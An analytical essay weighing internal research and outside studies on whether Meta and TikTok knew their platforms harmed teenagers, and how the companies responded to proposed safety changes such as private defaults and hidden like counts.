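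In 2018 researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and matched their answers to a month of data on their behaviour. They estimated that 55% had mild problematic use and 3.1% had severe problematic use. Facebook later published a paper that gave 3.1% as an upper bound. The plaintiffs' lawyers call this false because it ignores the 55%. The published wording is defensible only if "mild" cases do not count as problematic use, and the internal label suggests the researchers thought those cases did count.

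The estimate rose in 2019, when researchers rewrote the questions to resemble standard mental health scales and surveyed 42,000 people in several countries. Users now counted as having problematic use if, very often or all the time, they both suffered in some part of life, such as sleep, relationships or productivity, and either lacked control over their use or felt guilty about it. By this test, 12.5% of people had problematic use. Another 11% reported frequent damage to their lives but only sometimes lacked control. The fourfold increase from the earlier 3.1% probably owes more to the new questions and countries than to any change in Facebook, but it shows that a company has considerable room to choose which number to call the prevalence of the problem.

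Both studies concerned Facebook users in general. The better evidence on teenagers dates from 2023, when researchers began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In early results, 37% reported low "attentiveness" on Instagram, meaning they used it habitually or without intending to, and 28% had difficulty controlling their use when they wanted to. In a separate survey that year of 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries, the figures for teenagers were nearly 40% and 20%. Users with low attentiveness or low control reported roughly 17% to 25% more interference with school, work or relationships.

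The study of American teenagers found no association between their answers about attentiveness and either family income or parental supervision. The lawyers take this to confirm that parents are not to blame, but a missing association does not establish that. The link with interference in daily life has a different weakness, because both measures come from the same questionnaire. A teenager who is having a bad month may rate her self-control and her schoolwork more harshly, regardless of Instagram's effect on her.

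Company records avoid some of this. According to one document, 43.3% of teenagers on Instagram opened it at least once a week between midnight and 4 a.m., though only 4.1% spent 18 minutes or more on it in those hours. Among teenagers with a problematic pattern of late-night use, two thirds began a session from a notification. Meta directly controls whether those notifications are sent.

Teenagers also told researchers that they wanted to spend less time on Instagram but couldn't. Wells and colleagues report that an Instagram research manager told coworkers that teenagers often felt "addicted" and knew that what they saw was bad for their mental health but felt unable to stop. The manager was describing users for whom more time on Instagram did not mean more value, although Zuckerberg has defended time spent as a proxy for whether people find the platform valuable.

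### What the ranking system showed to unhappy teenagers

Surveys about Instagram as a whole do not isolate the effects of its ranking system, and a company could in principle keep Instagram while changing what the feed maximises. A study from the 2023–24 school year comes closer to isolating those effects. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report from October 2025, reports that Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers about whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then manually reviewed a sample of the content those teenagers had seen over three months.

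"Eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. These posts prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating. Violent, risky, distressing or otherwise mature posts made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw. Meta's existing screening tools for catching rule-breaking posts missed 98.5% of the material that the researchers thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

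This design is stronger than the 2019 surveys in one respect, because researchers checked the posts themselves instead of relying on teenagers' memory of them. They wrote that they still could not establish the direction of causation, since teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking the posts out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought the method was robust and said much of what people consume on social media comes from the feed, not from searching. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the research proof of the company's commitment to understanding young people and said Meta had halved the age-restricted content shown to teenagers on Instagram since July 2025.

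The uncertainty about the direction of causation matters less here than for the claim that Instagram causes eating disorders. Suppose the girls were already unhappy and lingered on pictures of thin women for that reason. A system that predicts engagement would learn from the lingering and show them more. Meta would not have caused the original unhappiness, but it would be largely responsible for the posts the girls were shown, which would follow from the system's objective without any malfunction.

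The school districts' brief quotes one employee who wrote that "optimizing for sessions just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers". According to an internal slide, bullying, suicide and self-injury content, and violent content were more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. Employees wrote on another slide that ranking models "cause" setbacks by increasing the share of posts that are ineligible for recommendation under Meta's own rules.

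These remarks are unusually relevant because they are about the target itself, but they are thinly documented. The employee's sentence comes with no method or sample, and the difference in prevalence could partly reflect which accounts teenagers follow. The most direct test would be to cut the weight on engagement for a random group of teenagers and compare the number of harmful posts they see with the number other teenagers see. Meta ran ranking experiments routinely and was well placed to run this one.

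### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Facebook's researchers planned an experiment on the broader question, a deactivation study code-named Project Mercury. They would ask randomly chosen users to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as normal. The measurement company Nielsen would help collect surveys and smartphone data, and Facebook would add its own logs. The outcomes included well-being, political polarisation, news consumption and daily social life. Staff described the study as one of their first attempts to measure Facebook's causal effect on people's lives, and thought its design was of much higher quality than outside research.

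Before the main study, they ran pilot tests. According to slides from September 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. The company then halted the project and, according to Firstpost's summary of the filings, privately questioned whether the data were valid.

The reason it gave internally was that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. This is a serious objection about expectation effects, which random assignment doesn't remove. In a drug trial, patients who get a sugar pill don't know it, so hope affects both groups about equally. But people who leave Facebook for a week know they have left. A participant who has read for years that Facebook is bad for her may expect to feel better after quitting, and may then feel better, or say so, for that reason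 alone.

This weakness was also foreseeable in 2019. The month-long study would have had it too, and the researchers had presumably accepted it when they called that design superior. They could have tried to measure it, for instance by asking participants beforehand whether they expected to feel better and checking whether only those who did improved. An outside experiment described by Northeastern University had its comparison group deactivate too, for one of the six weeks, to help rule out effects of the deactivation process itself.

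Some people inside the company doubted the explanation at the time. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due to media conditioning/perception". Expectation might account for only part of the improvement and Facebook for the rest, but abandoning the study meant that nobody would find out how much. Another employee wrote that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison" and, according to Firstpost, added an unhappy-face emoji. A third worried that if the results were bad and leaked, the company would look like tobacco firms that had kept their research to themselves.

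The plaintiffs treat the pilot as confirmation that Facebook harms mental health. Their account doesn't give the number of participants, their ages or the size of the improvements, so a reader can't tell whether the effect was large or whether any teenagers took part. The reported result is about Facebook, not Instagram. Leaving Facebook also removes the ranked feed, the notifications and the messages from friends all at once, so even a perfect version of Project Mercury would not have isolated the effect of what the feed maximises.

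Project Daisy, an earlier and narrower experiment, gave the company some reason to be wary of self-reports about the causes of distress. Teenagers in focus groups had said that the count of likes under their photos made them anxious. The company hid the counts in a test, and employees told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they "didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". The teenagers may have been wrong about the cause, or the measures may not have been sensitive enough to detect the change.

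### TikTok's findings

Much less of TikTok's research is public, and part of that came out through a redaction error. In October 2024, 14 attorneys general sued the company. Kentucky officials blacked out the internal material in their complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could still copy and paste the hidden text. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reviewed about 30 pages of it for *States probed TikTok for years*, mostly summaries of studies and messages, before a judge sealed the complaint.

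According to Kentucky's lawyers, TikTok had determined that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos, and since a video can last eight seconds, "an average user is likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes. That arithmetic works only if every video is eight seconds long and the user watches all 260 in one sitting. The definition in KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* is much less dramatic. A user reaches the "habit moment" after watching at least 260 videos in the first week of having an account, or about 37 a day.

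The article discusses the habit moment in connection with keeping users, so TikTok may have been looking for the level of early use after which people tend to stay. If so, the finding is a correlation, and people who like the app more will both watch more in their first week and stay longer. The school districts' lawyers describe the habit moment as the point where use changes from voluntary to automatic. They may have evidence for this in the redacted record, but the number does not establish it. The number does suggest that TikTok measured habit formation as part of its ordinary work on growth.

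TikTok staff wrote that compulsive use "correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", including weaker memory formation, less empathy and more anxiety, and that it interferes with sleep, school and time with loved ones. MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* attributes the report to an internal group called "TikTank", while the school districts' lawyers attribute nearly the same sentence to a 2021 analysis by the Trust and Safety team. The Nebraska Attorney General later officially released the wording from his state's complaint, along with a statement that the product has compulsive use "baked into it". The quotations are very likely accurate because three sets of lawyers repeat them, but all three appear to be quoting the same research, so the repetition doesn't strengthen the scientific evidence.

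None of the quoted passages gives a sample, a measure of compulsive use or the strength of any correlation. The list of effects may summarise outside studies. TikTok's staff did follow such studies, and cited research in which minors who spent over three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health.

In TikTok's own surveys from 2020, fear of getting addicted was among the leading reasons people gave for deleting the app, and teenagers in its focus groups acknowledged that they sometimes "lack agency" on it. One employee followed several accounts devoted to sadness and pain and reported that it took 20 minutes to drop into a "negative" filter bubble, a feed dominated by such material. The test shows how quickly the system responds to a signal of unhappiness, which fits with what Meta found in 2023–24, but it is weak evidence of how often teenagers end up in such a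 feed, since it involved one person who had gone looking for sad videos.

After a 2022 Forbes report about children stripping on TikTok's live-streaming service, the company investigated and found that a high number of under-age streamers were receiving virtual gifts, which have monetary value, for doing so. A TikTok official concluded that "the content that gets the highest engagement may not be the content we want", which closely describes a misspecified objective.

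The other document, a TikTok "Product Experience Report" from around March 2019, supports the opposite conclusion. In it, an employee noted parents' complaints that their children were addicted and called this "concerning for young minds" but "a good thing for the platform". If the lawyers have quoted the report fairly, the employee saw compulsive use as a benefit to the company, not just a harm to accept. But this is one employee's comment, and the lawyers have quoted only fragments.

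TikTok's spokesperson, Alex Haurek, said that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and he pointed to safety features such as default screen-time limits. He could be right about the context. Meta's slides show how easily a headline can give a percentage without saying which group it describes, and the same may have happened to TikTok's findings. But Meta published two presentations with its objections written beside them, so readers can check both, while TikTok has not published the studies behind the extracts it disputes.

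The table sorts the main studies by the strongest kind of evidence in the results described above.

| Evidence | Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Facebook problematic use, 2018 | 20,000 US users | 55% mild, 3.1% severe |
| Self-report | Instagram teen survey, October 2019 | About 2,600 US and UK teenagers | 16 traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram |
| Self-report | Instagram "hard life moments", November 2019 | Fewer than 150 girls on body image | About a third felt worse, two thirds better or no different |
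| Self-report | Instagram appearance comparison | Over 50,000 users | 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance |
| Self-report | Béjar's bad-experiences survey, 2021 | Instagram users, including those aged 13 to 15 | Counts of bullying, sexual advances and other events in the past seven days |
| Self-report | TikTok user surveys, 2020 | Not published | Fear of addiction a leading reason for deleting the app |
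| Correlation | Meta 12-country survey, 2023 | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults | Low control went with more interference in daily life |
| Correlation | Instagram body dissatisfaction, 2023–24 | 1,149 teenagers | 10.5% against 3.3% eating-disorder-adjacent posts |
| Correlation | TikTok compulsive use, 2021 | Not published | Associated with anxiety, poor memory and other effects |
| Experiment | Project Daisy, reported 2020 | Not published | No change in overall well-being when likes were hidden |
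| Experiment | Project Mercury pilot, 2020 | Not published | Less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison after a week off Facebook |

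## Was the evidence strong enough to count as knowledge of harm?

A company knows that its product harms teenagers only if the product does harm them and the company believes this on good evidence. An executive who believed the "one in three teen girls" slide in 2019 may have been right. But the figure came from fewer than 150 girls judging the causes of their own feelings, so if she was right, it was partly by luck.

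A company with weaker evidence may still have a suspicion or a credible warning. A suspicion is a reason to investigate, like the one TikTok had after an employee's test account filled with sad videos in 20 minutes. A credible warning is evidence good enough that a careful person would take precautions or run a proper test, even though the warning may turn out to be false. If a company had only a suspicion, critics can fairly accuse it of not looking. After a credible warning, they can accuse it of taking risks with other people's health. The accusation that it accepted the harm itself requires knowledge. (Courts apply their own standards of proof, which need not match this scale.)

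Critics also have to say what the company knew. It might have known that many girls on Instagram are unhappy, that Instagram makes them unhappier, or that ranking for engagement is the reason it does. Each is harder to establish than the one before. Meta's internal surveys are good evidence for the first and weak evidence for the second. Outside researchers have better evidence on the second, though mostly about adults, and very little on the third.

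### Experiments on leaving the platforms

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a deactivation study in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who left Facebook reported greater well-being than those who stayed. They also spent more time socializing with family and friends and watching television alone. Facebook's own deactivation test, the Project Mercury pilot, took place the same year the paper appeared, and its result was in the same direction.

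Meta then took part in a much larger study around the 2020 presidential election, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. The outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 each to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week only. Participants reported before and after how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

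Those who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations compared with the control group, and those who left Instagram by 0.041. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the group to only slightly above the 52nd percentile. The average psychological intervention, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, produces an improvement of about 0.27.

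The Instagram result is also statistically weak. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests, a few will look impressive by chance. After correcting for this, the Instagram effect no longer met the threshold they had set in advance. But among women aged 18 to 24 the improvement was 0.111, more than twice as large as in any other group. This comparison calls for some caution because the researchers had not planned it. Still, critics had singled out young women long before anyone saw the data, so the result is less likely to be due to chance than if the largest improvement had been among, say, men over 25.

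The control group's week off reduces the expectation problem that Facebook cited when it abandoned Project Mercury. It does not remove it, because people who stay off for six weeks know they have made the bigger change. Allcott and colleagues accept that they cannot rule it out. The extra $125 might also improve some people's mood.

Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, including TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with its rivals rather than with time offline. If all these apps harm people in similar ways, an experiment on one of them will miss most of the harm they do together. But it gives a better idea of how much good Meta could have done by acting alone, which is probably less than its critics assume.

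The researchers also reanalysed their own data with the methods that most outside studies use, comparing heavy and light users or following the same people over time. The results differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes had the wrong sign. Correlations like those in Meta's surveys could therefore overstate or understate the harm to teenagers, and nobody can tell which without an experiment.

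### Facebook's arrival on campus

Deactivation studies remove one person from a network while her friends stay on it. She may miss out on party invitations and jokes, and keep comparing herself with friends whose habits the platform has already changed. To learn what a platform does to a whole community, researchers need a case where nearly everyone joined at once.

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's early expansion as a natural experiment. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until the general public could join in September 2006. They matched the dates it reached 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national student health survey, then compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet. The comparison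 works if students at both groups of colleges would have followed similar trends without Facebook, and they tested this assumption in several ways.

Poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers equate this to two more depressed students in every 100, on top of the 25 who would have been depressed anyway. The effect grew the longer students were on the platform, at least over the first few semesters. It was strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics already put them at higher risk. In that group, more students were diagnosed with depression and more took antidepressants. On fairly strong assumptions, Facebook's arrival would account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

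This is probably the best evidence that a social network can worsen young people's mental health. It is much weaker evidence against ranking by engagement, because Facebook had no news feed at the time. The researchers think the cause was unfavourable comparison with other students. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus and might feel left out, and Facebook's arrival changed what students believed about how much their peers drank. The researchers found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use was responsible. If comparison is the main problem, some of the harm comes from putting everyone's social life on display, and a company could rewrite its ranking formula without removing that harm.

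### What the reviewers concluded

A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine reviewed the research in December 2023. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), it concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health "at the population level". Most of the studies it found measured correlations at a single point in time, and the correlations were small. The committee also warned that good and bad experiences could cancel out in population averages, and accepted that social media is associated with harm among some adolescents. *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) refers to a "lack of robust evidence", but the committee did not declare the platforms safe. Some adolescent mental health experts disputed the conclusion, according to The Columbian's *Teens’ social media focus of report*.

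The argument over experiments has been much less polite. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled the results of 27 experiments in a meta-analysis and wrote that average effects were "no different from zero". *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* quotes this line and argues that he used an invalid design and erroneous data. Zach Rausch and his collaborator Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist best known for blaming smartphones and social media for the decline in young people's mental health, objected in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024) that Ferguson had overlooked consistent benefits in the experiments lasting several weeks.

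The length of an experiment could well matter, because people who give up a habit may be restless for a few days, and an experiment that ends too early might record the restlessness and miss the benefit. But the reanalysis also had problems. Rausch and Haidt acknowledged that critics had faulted them for averaging the studies without giving more weight to the larger ones. The statistician Matthew Jané, in *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response*, called their conclusion "extremely misleading". In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, he also described Ferguson's effect sizes as miscalculated.

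The rival estimates are closer together than the tone of the debate suggests. *Researchers agree on a solid consensus*, a commentary by Males, who is sceptical of the case against social media, puts Ferguson's figures below 0.08 standard deviations, Jané's first estimate below 0.09, and the highest figures from Haidt's side at about 0.20. The lower figures would move someone from the middle of the group to the 53rd percentile, and the highest would move them to the 58th. The underlying experiments are often tiny. Allcott and colleagues list two one-week studies with roughly 150 people each, one of which found an improvement of 0.02 and the other 0.47. Jané's group concluded that the evidence from such experiments "is not very good", which seems right, and no method of averaging will fix that.

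### Small averages and badly harmed minorities

Suppose 10,000 teenagers use an app. It makes 500 of them more depressed by 0.8 standard deviations and has no effect on the other 9,500. The average harm is 500 × 0.8 ÷ 10,000, or 0.04 standard deviations, almost exactly the effect that the election study found for Instagram. But the harm to those 500 is large. A girl among them who started with an average level of depression would end up more depressed than about 79% of her peers.

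Suppose the app also comforts 2,000 lonely teenagers, each by 0.2 standard deviations. Their total gain of 400 cancels the total loss of 400 among the 500, so the average effect is zero. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that its app was harmless, even though it had harmed the 500.

An average of 0.04 could equally mean that 10,000 teenagers each felt very slightly worse, which hardly anyone would notice. The campus study suggests that harm is concentrated, since the students most at risk did worst. The election study offers less support, because Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who started out happier and those who started out unhappier. But that comparison split the sample in half, so it could easily miss a badly affected 5% among thousands of people whom the platform barely affected.

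Whether anyone can identify the 500 matters a good deal in judging what a company knew. Outside researchers usually can't, because they have only a questionnaire. Meta can combine questionnaires with records of what each teenager saw, as it did in its 2023–24 study of teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies. After that study, a reassuring average was no longer a good answer to questions about that group.

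### Trials with younger people

Both pre-election deactivation studies recruited mainly by offering money to Facebook or Instagram users, and the larger one excluded everyone under 18. Newer studies, which vary in design, have moved towards younger people. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, researchers followed 373 people aged 18 to 24 for two weeks and then offered them a week off five platforms. Several psychologists told reporters that bias limited the study's value because participants chose whether to take the break and there was no control group (The Star, *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break*, 2025).

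Powers Health's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025) quotes John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist and one of the researchers, as saying that "the variance was just so tremendous". Some participants felt much better and others noticed little change. This would fit a minority suffering most of the harm, but moods also vary from week to week for ordinary reasons, and the study had no control group to separate the two explanations.

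Loneliness did not change in that study, but *Reducing social media use decreases loneliness regardless of gender* (2026) reports that it fell in a randomised trial with young people who already had anxiety and depression. The benefit did not depend on how much participants compared themselves with others. This counts slightly against the theory that comparison causes the harm, though loneliness is only one outcome and comparison may matter more for body image or depression.

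Britain's technology department (DSIT) commissioned a month-long pilot with 309 families of teenagers aged 13 to 17. According to DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), teenagers tried a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or the removal of certain apps. Interviewers spoke to them and their parents before and after. MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026) reports that the government announced better sleep and less stress, and said the results supported its plan to ban social media for under-16s. The government read too much into interviews with families who knew what they were testing. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that many of the teenagers felt cut off from friends. A ban might partly solve this problem, since they would presumably have felt less cut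 off if their friends had been offline too.

Better trials have started only recently. Syfrah, a site that copies trial registrations, lists a study of 500 children aged 11 to 14 that began in September 2024 and was still under way in 2026. Its investigators describe it as the first field experiment in that age group. Power, a similar site, lists what may be the same trial, in which Georgetown University researchers block social media apps on adolescents' phones for three months. ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* describes a British trial planned for November 2025 to March 2026. It would compare schools that use an app meant to reduce social media use among pupils in Years 9 and 10 with schools that don't. Comparing whole schools could capture some of the effects of a peer group cutting back together.

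### Which harms the companies knew about

The companies' knowledge of unwanted contact was more certain than their knowledge of other harms. NYU Stern, the business school where Haidt works, summarises a paper by Haidt and Rausch that separates such "direct" harms from depression. The summary cites Meta's internal research, which found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15, or about 5.7 million teenagers, receive unwanted sexual advances each week. Such reports describe an event, not its cause, and even if half of them were mistaken, nearly three million would remain. Meta's leaders knew that this was happening on a large scale once Béjar emailed them his survey figures in October 2021. They could not conclude from those figures that the engagement target caused it, because strangers can send messages even on an app with no ranked feed.

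Meta can also count how often users see harmful posts, because it records what it shows each user. But reviewers may disagree about whether a post is harmful, and a user can see a harmful post without being hurt by it.

Knowledge of compulsive use is less secure. Teenagers know best whether they meant to close an app an hour ago, but they are poorly placed to judge whether it caused their bad marks. Haidt and Rausch count damage to sleep among the direct harms because 45% of American teenagers say that social media damages theirs, but this also asks teenagers to judge a cause. The National Academies committee noted that researchers had studied dysfunctional social media use less thoroughly than gaming disorder.

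In the experiment before the 2018 midterms, Allcott and colleagues found that people who had left Facebook for four weeks used it less afterwards and put a lower price on access to it. They may have broken a habit or learned that they could manage without Facebook. Either way, their earlier use had overstated how much they valued it, which weakens Zuckerberg's defence of time spent as a proxy for value. Together with the internal surveys, these results justify saying that Meta knew many users struggled to control their use. Meta's evidence that the product's design was responsible was strong enough to count as a credible warning, and it was stronger for late-night sessions that began with a notification.

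Knowledge is hardest to establish for depression, because the company must infer a cause. By the end of 2020, Meta had the Project Mercury pilot and the published Facebook experiment. Neither was about teenagers on Instagram, and participants' expectations could explain part of both results. The campus study made the warning harder to dismiss from 2022, but the election study's results appeared only in 2025, so they cannot show what an executive was entitled to believe in 2020. "Credible warning" describes the evidence on both depression and body image better than "knowledge" does. The published extracts from TikTok's research show that the company at least suspected harm, and its full studies might show more.

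### Who can rely on the uncertainty?

In an interview that Haidt and Rausch quote in their introduction to a guest post by David Stein, Zuckerberg said that most high-quality research suggests "no causal connection at a broad scale" between social media and young people's mental health. This is a defensible description of the reviews. Researchers who have spent years on the question still disagree about whether the average effect is worth worrying about, and it would be unfair to say that Meta's leaders knew the answer all along.

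But the disagreement is partly due to the companies' hold on the data. The National Academies committee complained of their "extremely tight control" over data and algorithms, and the Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* (2023) reports that the committee called on the companies to open their data to researchers. The committee accepted that companies have some good reasons to refuse, including users' privacy and trade secrets, but these reasons don't explain why a company would not use its own data to answer the question for itself.

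A company can also run experiments that outsiders cannot. Meta could lower the weight on engagement for some teenagers and survey the mood of both those teenagers and the rest. Users in a ranking test generally do not know which version of the feed they have, so neither expectation nor payment would distort the comparison much. To capture effects among friends, Meta could change the feed for all the teenagers in only some cities, and it could run the experiment for a year. This would test the ranking objective itself, which neither the deactivation studies nor the campus study did.

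The lack of proof therefore helps Meta against the charge that it knew it was causing depression, but helps much less against the charge that it had a credible warning and kept running the risk. Jason Nagata, a paediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Columbian that parents and policymakers have to make decisions now, without the best evidence. Executives who set engagement targets also have to decide without it, but they can get that evidence much more easily.

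Meta could have run a trial on teenagers' depression. It had helped to recruit more than 35,000 adults for the election study, and the trial that Power lists, with far fewer resources, involves asking parents or guardians for consent. The strongest objection is that experiments on children's mental health need more care than a test of button colours. Meta would have needed parents' consent to follow teenagers over months, and it might have recruited only unusual families, so the trial would have been slower and its results less general.

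## What did the companies do after the findings?

Meta and TikTok could have changed their products without waiting for a perfect trial. Employees at both companies had already proposed many changes, and their colleagues had often estimated how much each one would reduce use, growth or revenue. Outsiders can use those estimates to see what executives expected to lose by agreeing to a change.

Most of the detail comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. The school districts' lawyers were looking for cases where executives refused safety changes and had no reason to describe changes that were approved without argument. The number of cases below therefore doesn't indicate how often Meta or TikTok turned such changes down.

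### Private accounts for teenagers

The best-documented decision concerns whether new teenage accounts on Instagram should start private, so that only approved followers can see their posts. In August 2018 Guy Rosen, a senior Meta executive, emailed Mosseri that abuse begins when someone looks up a girl on Instagram, messages her, and they start to talk. In autumn 2019 a Meta researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them thought that younger users and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended this for all teenagers, along with limits on who could tag or mention them or add them to group messages.

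Meta asked its growth team, which works to increase the number of users and how often they return, how private defaults would affect use of Instagram. The team first replied that the change would "likely smash engagement", and later estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. Another internal estimate was that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. If both estimates are right, that is about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented in the first year for each teenager lost. Many of these would presumably have been ordinary spam, but even if only a small share were dangerous, the change would prevent many dangerous messages each day.

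In April 2020 Meta's leaders, whom the lawyers don't identify, told the researchers that the company would create no new default settings. The researchers then defended the decision in an internal note, arguing that the proposed limits would stop new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. That reason is plausible, since a teenager who paints or skateboards may well want strangers to see it. But the leaders had asked for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made", so the note is poor evidence of their reasons.

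The proposal came up again in August 2020. Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team objected, predicting 2.2% fewer daily teenage users within five years. Meta did not launch it. One employee later wrote that "the growth impact was too high". This is probably the brief's clearest evidence of motive, because five teams with different jobs agreed and the only recorded objection was about growth.

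Meta made part of the change in 2021. According to *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), its account of its safety work, the company restricted adults from starting private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to. It also announced that new accounts would be private by default for users under 16 in the United States and under 18 in some other countries, and encouraged existing users under 16 to switch to private accounts.

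The private default was only a preselected option on a screen that asked new users whether they wanted a public or a private account. The lawyers cite testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023, that Meta knew this design would produce fewer private accounts and chose it because of concerns about growth. The limit on messages also had gaps. In February 2022 Meta declared an internal emergency because teenagers were still getting message requests from adults they had no connection with. Half of all message requests to teenagers came from adults, partly because the limit did not cover senders whose age Meta couldn't predict.

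One employee complained that the 2021 default had a "terrible impact on teen engagement" and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". The lawyers quote this to show that Meta was trying to please regulators. The complaint also helps Meta, because it suggests that the company accepted a loss of engagement. And if the benefit was undetectable, the earlier delay may have harmed fewer teenagers than the lawyers claim. The lawyers calculate that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors, or roughly 5.4 million a day. The calculation assumes that Meta's forecast was correct and that every unwanted message to a teenager came from an adult.

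In September 2024, Meta began extending private settings to existing teenage users through Teen Accounts, about five years after the researcher's recommendation. Five senators from both parties have since written to Zuckerberg to ask about the delay, according to *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz.

### Like counts and cosmetic filters

Hiding like counts would have cost Meta much less. In the tests known as Project Daisy, advertising revenue fell by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Overall well-being did not change, as employees told Zuckerberg, but users compared likes less often, and researchers concluded that users would be significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves. Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes, but he was unconvinced that a full launch would be positive.

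Employees recorded two reasons for holding Daisy back. One called it "pretty negative to FB metrics", and another wrote that Instagram would need stronger evidence than it had presented to Zuckerberg in February. Platformer reports that Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive. Both reasons could be sincere, since executives want more evidence for a change that does more harm to metrics. But some of the safety staff thought that no well-being proposal could meet the standard. One wrote that if Daisy couldn't launch, even with its supporting research and the company's public statements about it, they doubted that any broad well-being change could.

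In 2021 Meta released hidden likes as an optional setting. Only 0.72% of users chose it after launch, and 3.48% of young Instagram users turned it on between January 2023 and March 2025. It became the default for teenagers only under the 2026 settlement.

The decision on cosmetic-surgery filters was more clearly Zuckerberg's. These filters simulate the results of surgery on a user's face, and Meta knew that teenage girls were among their heaviest users. The company banned them temporarily in October 2019 and consulted 18 outside experts. A large majority recommended prohibiting the filters, citing known effects on body image and mental health.

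Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020, so people could make and share the filters, but he kept Instagram from promoting them or listing them in its gallery of effects. According to an internal document, "competitiveness/growth" was one of the key considerations, and any restriction would probably reduce engagement if people went elsewhere. The lawyers quote no estimate of how many would. They also don't list the other considerations, so growth may not have been the main one.

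One senior executive told Zuckerberg in writing that the decision on the filters was wrong. The executive had two teenage daughters, one of whom had been hospitalized twice, partly because of body dysmorphia, obsessive distress about perceived flaws in one's appearance. Another warned that critics would "rightly" accuse the company of putting growth ahead of responsibility. Zuckerberg had the experts' advice and at least one written objection, although neither proves that the filters would cause the harm they feared.

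### Requests for well-being staff

Some refusals had little to do with engagement. In April 2017 Kevin Systrom, who then ran Instagram, asked Zuckerberg for more people to work on safety problems that particularly affected women and teenagers. Zuckerberg replied that he supported the projects but probably couldn't provide 13 engineers soon, because Facebook had "more extreme issues". Instagram's team for protecting users had 22 engineers that October, when the service had more than 850 million monthly users.

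In April 2019 another executive asked for 24 more staff to work on problematic use, social comparison and related issues. Zuckerberg did not reply. Mosseri wrote that he didn't see Instagram paying for them "any time soon", and the team had to work with its existing staff.

Clegg made the best-known request on 27 August 2021, shortly before the Wall Street Journal began publishing Haugen's documents. He told Zuckerberg that well-being work was "under-staffed and fragmented across teams" and that Meta was not on track to succeed on problematic use or on suicide and self-injury. In November he sent a smaller proposal and pointed out that the matter had become more urgent. He got no reply to either, and no extra staff. In a text message that autumn, Zuckerberg told confidants that he would not call child safety his main focus, because he was more focused on other areas such as the metaverse,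 the virtual world that Meta was trying to build. (The lawyers supplied the words "child safety" in brackets, so the message itself may have been less explicit.)

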